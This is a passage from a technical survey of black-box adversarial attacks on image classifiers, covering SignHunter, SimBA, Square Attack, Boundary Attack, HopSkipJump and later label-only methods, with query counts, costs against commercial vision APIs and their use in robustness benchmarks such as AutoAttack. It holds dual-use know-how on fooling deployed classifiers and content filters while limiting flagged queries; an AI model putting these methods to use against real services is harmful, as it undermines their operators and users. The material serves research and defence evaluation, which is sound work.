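An attacker who moves every number by the same amount uses only the signs of the slopes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, therefore searched for the signs directly, without estimating the slopes' sizes. Their attack, SignHunter, starts by moving every number up or down by the full ε. It then reverses all the directions at once, followed by the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single numbers. Each reversal takes one query, and the attacker keeps it only if it helps.

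Suppose an image has four numbers, and raising each one alone by ε changes the margin by −0.05, +0.01, +0.04 and +0.03, respectively. The attacker starts with all four raised by ε.

| Query | Directions tested | Change in margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up, up, up | +0.03 | start |
| 2 | down, down, down, down | −0.03 | keep |
| 3 | up, up, down, down | −0.11 | keep |
| 4 | up, up, up, up | +0.03 | undo |
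| 5 | down, up, down, down | −0.01 | undo |
| 6 | up, down, down, down | −0.13 | keep |

The sixth query finds the best combination, and reversing either of the last two numbers would make it worse. After three queries the attacker had achieved most of the possible fall, although one sign was still wrong. When a block contains slopes of both signs, the larger slopes determine which way it moves, and finer reversals correct the rest later.

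If F is close to linear over the whole distance ε, a complete search does at least as well as FGSM with the true gradient. The search takes about 2d queries, or 536,406 for Inception v3, so this guarantee does not help an attacker limited to 10,000 queries. No search could recover every sign within that budget, even if each query returned the exact number of wrong signs. That number has d + 1 possible values, so each query would provide at most log₂(d + 1) bits, about 18 here. Finding all 268,203 signs would therefore take at least about 14,900 queries.

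SignHunter rarely needs all the signs, because every query is a candidate adversarial example. It tests changes of the full permitted size and stops as soon as one of them fools the model. Changes this large also aren't erased by rounding to 8 bits. NES, by contrast, queries points very close to the current image only to measure a slope, and must then take a step. *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), the published version, reports an average of 579 queries for a standard ImageNet model and 12 for a classifier of handwritten digits.

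The method has less of an advantage under ℓ2 because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, while an ℓ2 constraint also allows large changes to a few important pixels. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the bandit attack was more efficient at success rates above about 35%.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked an ImageNet model whose developers had trained it to resist transfer attacks. The strongest transfer attack had raised the model's error rate to 33.4%. SignHunter raised it to 40.6% with 20 queries per image and to 90.8% with 1,000, so training against transfer attacks gave the model little protection against query attacks.

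*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) states that attacks such as SignHunter and Square Attack, which searches at random without estimating a gradient, need only dozens of queries, but SignHunter's average on ImageNet is 579. The number also varies between images, and Zheng and colleagues found that inputs far from the decision boundary take more queries.

### What theory predicts for large images

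If the gradient of F changes at a limited rate, the guaranteed fall in F from a step of well-chosen length is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. For NES this squared cosine is about n/d, so the attacker should need about d/n steps to match one step along the true gradient. Each step takes 2n queries, so the total is about 2d, regardless of the number of directions n. For Inception v3 that is again 536,406 queries.

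Published bounds also grow with dimension. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that Liu and colleagues proved a bound for ZO-SignSGD, a close relative of NES, in which the error after T steps is proportional to √(d/T). An image with four times as many numbers would then need four times as many steps for the same bound. Qin and colleagues made a weaker assumption, limiting how fast F can change but not how fast its slopes can change. Their bound on the number of queries grows as d³, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ for Inception v3.

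NES nevertheless completed targeted attacks with a median of 11,550 queries. The bounds give a number of queries sufficient for even the worst-case function of a given type, so an attack on a real classifier may need far fewer. They also apply to a harder task, reaching a point where the gradient almost vanishes. An attacker can stop as soon as the margin falls below zero, which for many images requires only a small decrease.

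Real gradients also have structure that the bounds don't account for. If neighbouring slopes are similar, the number of tiles is a better measure of the problem's size than the number of pixels. The ℓ∞ limit also helps the attacker. A step that changes every number by η has an ℓ2 length of η√d, so it gets longer as the image gets larger. The cosine between the NES estimate and the gradient shrinks in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel as long as F is roughly linear.

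Under an ℓ2 limit, the permitted length of the perturbation doesn't grow with the image, so this compensation is missing. Dimension also matters more when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation, as in ZOO, because the search must continue after crossing the boundary. The bagel attack used most of its 20,000 rounds to reach the boundary and the remaining 4,773, or about 1.2 million queries, to make the perturbation smaller.

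## Square Attack: random search without a gradient

An attacker using random search makes a random change to the input, queries the model on the result, and keeps the change if it helps. NES, by contrast, uses most of its queries to estimate gradients.

### SimBA: one direction, then its opposite

The simplest attack of this kind is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by 0.2. If the score of the correct class falls, they keep the change. If it doesn't, they try lowering the value by 0.2 instead, and if that doesn't help, they leave the value unchanged. Because the first attempt often works, an update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

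The attacker never uses the same direction twice, and all the directions are at right angles to each other, so no change can cancel or reinforce an earlier one. After T accepted changes, the perturbation therefore has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2√T, which is 2 after 100 changes and 5 after 625.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, adds or subtracts smooth wave patterns that cover the whole picture. On a sample photograph, 98% of these patterns lowered the correct class's score when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 images with a mean of 1,665 queries, and SimBA-DCT succeeded on 97.8% with a mean of 1,283. NES succeeded on 85.4% with a mean of 28,174, and its perturbations were more than twice as large. But the wave patterns don't suit every image. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT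 failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while SimBA succeeded on all of them.

SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, where the goal was to remove an image's top three labels. It succeeded on 70% of 50 random images within 5,000 queries, or $7.50, per image. After the attack, the service's top labels for one picture of camera equipment were "weapon" and "gun". The test on 50 images is much stronger evidence than the NES experiment's single photograph of skiers.

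SimBA's weakness is that it can't undo a change. If the ℓ2 norm is limited to 5, the attacker reaches that limit after 625 accepted changes, even if some of them later turn out to be unhelpful. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that SimBA's success rate stopped rising at this point. On ResNet-50 with this limit, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images, compared with 6.8% for the bandit attack. Researchers still use SimBA for comparison, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline.

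### How Square Attack works

Square Attack changes many pixels at once and can overwrite its earlier changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colour channels by ε, choosing at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
3. For each colour channel, choose at random between +ε and −ε, and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
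4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and otherwise restore what was there before.
5. Go back to step 2, using smaller squares as the attack proceeds, until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and a pixel's red value starts at 0.40. The first stripe raises it to 0.45. If a later square lowers the red channel, the value becomes 0.35, and another square may bring it back to 0.45. Each channel value is always a full ε above or below the original, unless that would take it below 0 or above 1.

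Each square initially covers 5% of the image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 2,509 pixels, or a square with sides of about 50 pixels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The side shrinks to 35 pixels after the first halving, 25 after the second and 3 after the last. Large squares can lower the margin quickly at the start, but later they would overwrite too much of the perturbation that already works.

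### Why full-size changes and why squares

Like SignHunter, Square Attack tests only changes of the full permitted size. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations usually change every number by the full ε, so the attacker loses little by ignoring smaller changes.

Square Attack uses squares because of how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. To change that sum as much as possible, the attacker has to change all of those pixels. Suppose the filter measures 3 by 3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square contains the whole filter in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14, and a 2 by 18 strip or 36 isolated pixels in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that for a given number of pixels, a square, or the shape nearest to one,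 gives the most positions.

Using one sign for the whole square helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. If all 2,500 slopes in a 50-by-50 square were equal, changing every pixel in the same direction would have 2,500 times the effect of changing one pixel. With a random sign for each pixel, most of the effects would cancel, leaving about 50 times the effect of changing one.

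The first argument covers only one layer and the second assumes equal slopes, so neither shows that squares fool a whole network. Andriushchenko and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing parts of the method in an experiment on ResNet-50. Every version succeeded on all the images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
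|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from changing adjacent pixels. The exact shape matters much less, since squares need only about a fifth fewer queries than random rectangles. Starting from a striped perturbation more than halves the median number of queries.

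### What the convergence argument assumes

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that after T steps of random search, the smallest expected gradient along the way is at most proportional to 1/√T, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero. It also assumes no limit on the perturbation, although the real attack always has one.

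The guarantee also assumes that random changes have, on average, some effect along every possible direction. Squares of a single colour don't meet this condition. If the slopes alternate between positive and negative in a chessboard pattern, a uniform square with an even side has no effect, because half of its pixels raise the margin and the other half lower it. The guarantee therefore covers only a variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel and channel. That variant took 153 queries in the experiment, twice as many as the attack without a guarantee, which relies on real gradients not alternating in this way.

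### Results on ImageNet

In the main comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts for each attack cover only the images on which it succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
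| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandit | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Bandit | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

Square Attack needs the fewest queries on average on every model, even though its average includes hard images on which the others failed. At Google's price, 197 queries would cost about 30 cents. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. The comparison is fairer to the bandit attack than earlier ones because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how the attack's published code selected test images. They then measured a failure rate of 9.8% under ℓ2 on Inception v3, compared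 with the 15.5% reported in *Prior Convictions*.

Perturbations are visible at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 4/255 (about 0.016). The attack needs more queries at the smaller ε. On Inception v3, the mean query count rises to 1,013 and the failure rate to 5.4%.

In targeted attacks, the attacker replaces the margin with a loss that uses every class's score. With the margin, the target class's strongest rival keeps changing, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that edits made against one rival undo those made against another. On Inception v3, the targeted attack succeeded on every image with a median of 2,859 queries. NES had needed 11,550 on the same model with the same ε, though on different images.

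An ℓ2 constraint limits the total size of the perturbation, so the attacker can't change each region independently. The ℓ2 version therefore erases the perturbation in one square so that it can add more in another. Of the attacks tested, it was the most reliable in the untargeted setting, but in the targeted setting it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

### A test for hidden gradients

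Researchers also use Square Attack to check whether a defence works. They measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should lower robust accuracy more. If a black-box attack lowers it more, the gradient is probably misleading the white-box attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list this among the signs that a defence merely hides its gradients. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

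Rounding alone can make gradients disappear. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that gives its top class a score extremely close to 1. Nearly all gradients of the loss that most gradient attacks use are then so small that the computer rounds them to zero. A gradient attack with this loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while Square Attack lowered it to 48.0%. Square Attack compares scores at points that are far apart, so a zero gradient at the current image doesn't stop it. Gradient-estimating attacks such as NES are more vulnerable because they compare scores at points close together. When Croce and Hein switched to a loss that avoids the rounding, the gradient attack lowered accuracy to 41.2%, which is below what Square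 Attack achieved.

Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three white-box attacks in a standard test called AutoAttack. Square Attack gets a single run of 5,000 queries per image, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The test has no settings to adjust, so researchers can't overrate their own defence by tuning an attack badly. For 48 of the 49 models tested that had no random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

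One of these models, a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best white-box attack in AutoAttack reduced this to 32.3%, while another white-box attack found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. The gap was larger when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a defence that averages the model's outputs over random points around the input. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.1% under a standard gradient attack and 0.4% under Square Attack.

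A small gap is weaker evidence. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It reduced one model's robust accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.9% for the best white-box attack, but that model has a mathematically proven robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. The model was robust, and the white-box attacks had missed a few adversarial examples.

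A defence isn't necessarily robust just because Square Attack does badly against it. One classifier with random components kept 79.3% accuracy under Square Attack but only 11.7% under the best gradient attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual signs of hidden gradients, including a black-box attack beating a white-box one, don't catch every case.

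AutoAttack became the standard for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. Square Attack is also still used on its own. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), a study of a newer type of neural network, describes it as a strong baseline for black-box evaluation.

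### Patches and strokes

Random search also works when the attacker may change only a small part of the picture, but by any amount. The perturbation is then visible, like a sticker or a scratch. Patch-RS, from 2022, searches for the position and content of a single patch. IMPACT, from 2025, uses an evolutionary search to find several irregular patches.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses strokes, which are thin coloured rectangles at any angle, typically 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. About 21 strokes cover 1% of a 224-by-224 image if they are one pixel wide, or 2% if they are two pixels wide. The attacker tries 25 random strokes, adds the one that gives the correct class the lowest score, and repeats this until the strokes cover the chosen share of the image. The attacker then repeatedly removes one stroke and tries 25 replacements, keeping a replacement only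 if it lowers the score further.

On ResNet-50, the replacement phase raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Part of this gain may come from using more queries, because the version without replacement stopped at the coverage limit even though the budget was 10,000 queries. At 1% coverage, it reached that limit after 14 strokes of 36 pixels each, which took 350 queries at 25 per stroke.

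Most published comparisons between STROKE and competing methods reuse figures from the IMPACT paper. Gupta and colleagues reran all three methods on the same images and hardware only for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 2% coverage and at most 10,000 queries. The mean query count for these runs includes each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
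|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE averages slightly fewer queries than IMPACT only because it fails less often. If only successful attacks were counted, the means would be about 650 queries for STROKE and 440 for IMPACT, although IMPACT's successes probably include fewer hard images. STROKE is also about a hundred times faster, which matters more to a researcher testing many models than to an attacker who pays a service for each query.

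The success rates may also overstate STROKE's performance, because its 2% coverage limit applies to the average over all the images attacked together. Solved images receive no more strokes but still count towards the average, so the hardest images may have had much more than 2% of their area changed. For example, if 80% of the images were solved with 0.5% coverage each, the strokes could cover 8% of each remaining image before the average reached 2%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stopped them earlier.

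The reused figures are even less reliable. IMPACT's mean in the setting above was 1,044 queries in its own paper and 839 in the rerun, so differences of this size between papers mean little. Some gaps between STROKE and IMPACT are much larger. With 1% coverage and 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 95.8% of images against ViT-B/16, a transformer, and IMPACT on 88.4%. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 2% coverage, IMPACT succeeded on 57.8% and STROKE on 43.0%.

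Gupta and colleagues also got strong results with ellipses and circles instead of rectangles. The filter argument for squares can't explain STROKE's success against transformers, which don't slide small filters over the image as convolutional networks do.

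## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump: attacks that see only the label

Label-only attackers usually start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, because close to the original nearly every query returns the same label. Moving away from the original in a random direction until the label changes produces a huge perturbation. If the decision boundary is flat, a random direction in an image of 150,528 numbers runs almost parallel to it. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary, and the rest typically cross it only after several hundred times the shortest distance. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe such perturbations as very visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

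### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel and colleagues called their method Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from random pixels, and a targeted one from any picture that the model assigns to the target class. Each round has four steps:

1. Move the picture a short way in a random direction, then adjust it so that its distance from the original stays the same.
2. Query the model. If it gives the correct class again, undo the move and try another direction.
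3. If the model still errs, move the picture slightly towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the result if the model still errs, and otherwise return to the previous picture.

Suppose the picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original cat photograph. A step that covers 1% of the remaining distance brings it to 39.6, and about 230 such steps would bring it to 4. An attacker who only moved towards the original would soon reach the boundary and get stuck. The sideways moves take the picture to places where the boundary may lie closer to the original.

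The attacker sets the length of the sideways move by checking how often the model still gets the picture wrong afterwards. The boundary is nearly flat over a short enough distance, so the model should still be wrong after about half of random moves. If it is wrong far less often, the boundary curves too much over that distance and the attacker shortens the move; if it is wrong half the time or more, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way. This step has to shrink as the picture approaches the original, and the attack ends when the step is close to zero.

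Running the attack to this point on ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, which would cost $1,800 per image at Google's price. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed only 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. But Boundary Attack's perturbations were small, about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack on which ZOO is based.

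An attacker who only wants to fool a person wouldn't need most of those queries. The final perturbations changed a typical pixel value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, a change too small for an ordinary image file to record. In one targeted example, a picture the model labelled as a Dalmatian already looked like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, with no trace of the dog.

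Because Boundary Attack uses only labels, it also works against some defences that hide gradients. In defensive distillation, the defender trains a second network on the first network's outputs, using a method that pushes the second network's scores very close to 0 or 1 and so makes its gradients vanish. FGSM failed against two networks defended this way, but Boundary Attack succeeded against both. Its perturbations were about 8% longer than on the undefended network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10.

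### The test on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai services, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores, but the researchers gave their attack only the top name. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and counted an attack as successful if the service named a different brand or person, or none at all.

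The services were harder to fool than the ImageNet models. For a few pictures, such as those with the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations were as small as on ImageNet. Most were far larger, typically changing values by about 8 to 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and some left slightly noticeable noise. Brendel and colleagues chose the pictures themselves, showed five results for each service, and reported neither a success rate nor a query count, so the test doesn't show how often the attack would work on such a service or how many queries it would need.

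### HopSkipJump: learning from both answers

Boundary Attack discards every move that brings back the correct label, although that answer also contains information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Find the boundary between the current picture and the original by binary search, as in the attack on linear filters, and stop just on the side where the model errs.
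2. Draw random directions of length 1, move the picture a tiny distance δ along each, and query. Average the directions, reversing each one for which the model gave the correct class.
3. Take a large step along this average, halving its length until the model errs at the new point.

Write φ for the model's answer, +1 if it errs and −1 if it gives the correct class. With B directions, the average is

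v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, and the model misclassifies every image to the right of a vertical boundary line. The boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is then (1, 0).

| Direction tested | Model's answer | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | wrong | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | wrong | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | correct | (0.6, −0.8) |
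| (−0.6, −0.8) | correct | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (0.6, 0), which points exactly along the normal. With Boundary Attack, the attacker would have learned from the last two queries only that they had to try again. The length of 0.6 doesn't measure the gradient's size, because the labels would be the same if the scores changed ten times as fast across the boundary. But the average does give the attacker the gradient's direction, which is enough for the next step.

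Random directions cancel less completely than these four. For a flat boundary in an image of d numbers, the cosine of the angle between the average of B random directions and the normal is about √(2B/πd). With 100 directions and 150,528 numbers, this is 0.021, or an angle of about 88.8 degrees. If the attacker could weight the same 100 directions by exact scores, the cosine would be 0.026, so at the boundary, labels estimate the normal nearly as well as scores do. Far from the boundary, every query returns the same label and the average is pure noise, so each round starts with a binary search for the boundary.

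The attacker uses 100 directions in the first round and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so the 25th round uses 500. An attacker with 1,000 queries can run about five rounds, and one with 20,000 can run just over 40.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

One source of error is that the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues calculated how far this can turn the estimate away from the true gradient, even if the attacker averaged over infinitely many directions:

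cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here S is the score that the attacker can't see, ∇S is its gradient at the boundary, and L limits how fast that gradient can change. Doubling δ quadruples the possible loss. For larger images, the attacker has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/d to keep the possible loss the same.

Very short moves cause a different problem, because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a random move changes the picture's distance to the boundary by only about 1/388 of the move's length. If the remaining gap is much wider than this change, no move crosses the boundary. HopSkipJump therefore sets δ to the current distance from the original divided by d, and continues each ℓ2 binary search for about 26 queries, until the gap is narrow enough.

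At a distance of 10 from the original, δ is then about 0.00007, spread over all the numbers in the picture. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. With these settings the attack, like ZOO, works only on a model that accepts unrounded inputs.

Even after a careful search, the answers may be unevenly split. If the model errs on 90 of 100 queries, the average of φ is 0.8, and the estimate mostly reflects chance imbalance in the random directions. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average from every answer. Wrong answers then count as 0.2 and correct ones as −1.8, so each of the ten correct answers has nine times the weight of a wrong one.

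Chen and colleagues also proved that the attack converges, but only for an attacker who knows the true gradient. In that case, the attack approaches a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at right angles. Another part of the boundary may still be closer to the original, and they suspect that targeted attacks sometimes get trapped this way.

### Results at fixed budgets

Chen and colleagues compared three label-only attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance from the original after a given number of queries. The OPT attack searches over directions.

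| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump produced the smallest perturbations at every budget. Boundary Attack was worse than OPT at 5,000 queries but better at 20,000, so a comparison at a single budget can be misleading. With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median untargeted perturbation was well within the ℓ2 limit of 5 used in the tests of Square Attack. Its median targeted perturbation was still about twice that limit after 20,000 queries.

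These query budgets are realistic for a paying customer. Chen and colleagues give Google's limit as 1,800 requests per minute. 20,000 queries cost $30 and take 11 minutes at that rate, while Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours.

Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump matched a white-box attack on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compared their untargeted attack with a targeted white-box one, which had the harder task. Their targeted version did not match it within 25,000 queries. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, targeted HopSkipJump reached distances comparable to those of white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

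Random answers near the boundary make the attack less reliable. One defence the researchers tested classifies many random points around the input and returns the majority label. The attack became unstable because binary search could no longer locate the boundary. After they made the search coarser, the attack worked again, though slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

### Searching for the best direction

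An attacker can also search for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original. A binary search can measure the distance to the boundary in any direction using labels alone, and the attacker can use this distance in place of a score. The label-only version of NES also constructed a score, but used 50 queries for each value.

OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. Suppose the boundary is 10 away in the current direction, and 9.8 and 10.3 away in two nearby ones. The attacker turns towards the first nearby direction and away from the second, in proportion to the differences of 0.2 and 0.3. Measuring each distance requires a whole binary search. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that OPT used 98% of its queries on these measurements.

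Sign-OPT replaces most of these searches with a single query. The attacker moves a distance of 10 in the new direction and checks the label. If the model misclassifies the input there, the boundary is probably closer than 10, and if not, it is farther away. The attacker learns only whether the new direction is better. The method is very similar to HopSkipJump, which also combines many yes-or-no answers into a direction.

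RayS is designed for ℓ∞ limits. Like SignHunter, it moves every number in the input up or down by the same amount and reverses the signs of these changes in smaller and smaller blocks. The attacker uses one query to check whether a new direction fools the model at the best distance found so far. They run a binary search to measure the improvement only if it does.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker can often choose between two directions without measuring the distance to the boundary in either. It's enough to find a distance at which one direction fools the model and the other doesn't. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.40, and the boundary lies at 0.13 in one new direction and at 0.22 in another. Both fool the model at 0.40. At 0.20 only the first does, so the attacker keeps it and records 0.20 as the new best distance. This takes four queries, whereas measuring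 a single distance to within 0.001 takes about ten. If neither direction had fooled the model at 0.40, the attacker would have dropped both after two queries.

Each direction should have an even chance of beating the test distance. If the two directions are independent, the probability that exactly one succeeds is then ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so the attacker needs two tests on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues' improved version, ADBA-md, estimates this distance from measured boundaries instead of taking the midpoint. On six models, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for the midpoint version.

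The results below are for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, with ε at 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The query counts follow the form that Wang and colleagues use, and the success rates are close enough to make the counts comparable.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |

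Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11 on the same type of model with the same ε. The images differed, but an attack that gets only labels seems to need many times more queries.

Wang and colleagues also report a success rate of only 12.7% for HopSkipJump in this test, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Chen and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their attacks were within 0.05. Wang and colleagues may have used the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump, which doesn't minimise the largest change. The comparison with RayS is more informative because RayS was built for the ℓ∞ norm.

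### Differences between models and between runs

An attack that works well on one network can do badly on another. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, 2026) tried to reduce this variation with DACES, an evolutionary attack that assumes little about the boundary's shape. It usually draws 23 candidate perturbations at a time, ranks them by size with a penalty for any that don't fool the model, and draws the next group from around the better half.

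Unlike most label-only attacks, DACES starts at the original picture. It widens the search quickly until at least one candidate fools the model, then starts to reduce the perturbation. To save queries, it first tests only the candidate closest to the original, then about six candidates, and the whole group only near the boundary. This lets the search run for 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

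Duwe and colleagues compared it with several attacks on seven ImageNet models, three of which were adversarially trained. The other attacks included CGBA, which searches along a semicircle, and Triangle Attack, which uses triangles to approach the boundary. The table gives the perturbation size accumulated over 30,000 queries, in thousands, so lower is better.

| Attack | Lowest for any model | Highest for any model | Average |
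|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 90 | 214 | 146 |
| HopSkipJump | 85 | 363 | 186 |
| Triangle Attack | 162 | 381 | 257 |
| CGBA | 79 | 715 | 304 |

CGBA had the best result on three models and the worst on three others. Triangle Attack's results varied about as little as those of DACES in relative terms, but were much worse. DACES lost its lead on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where its average was third behind CGBA and HopSkipJump.

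Results can also vary between runs on the same model, because most of these attacks choose directions at random. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. The random choices therefore affected which adversarial example the attack found more than the size of its perturbation, though one image is little evidence. Duwe and colleagues averaged their results for DACES over ten runs. ADBA makes no random choices, so repeated attacks on the same image give the same result.

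### When some queries cost more than others

All these comparisons treat every query as equally expensive. On a social network that filters out banned pictures, a query that the filter flags may lead to the suspension of the attacker's account, while an accepted picture costs almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately:

cost = total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

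They measured both numbers on ResNet-50, treating the original class as the one the filter flags. The target median distance was 10 for the ℓ2 attacks and 8/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks.

| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
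| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Ranking these attacks by flagged queries gives the same order as ranking them by total queries, although some gaps narrow. OPT needs more than twice as many queries as Boundary Attack but only 29% more flagged ones. The order changes once the attacker redesigns the search to avoid flags.

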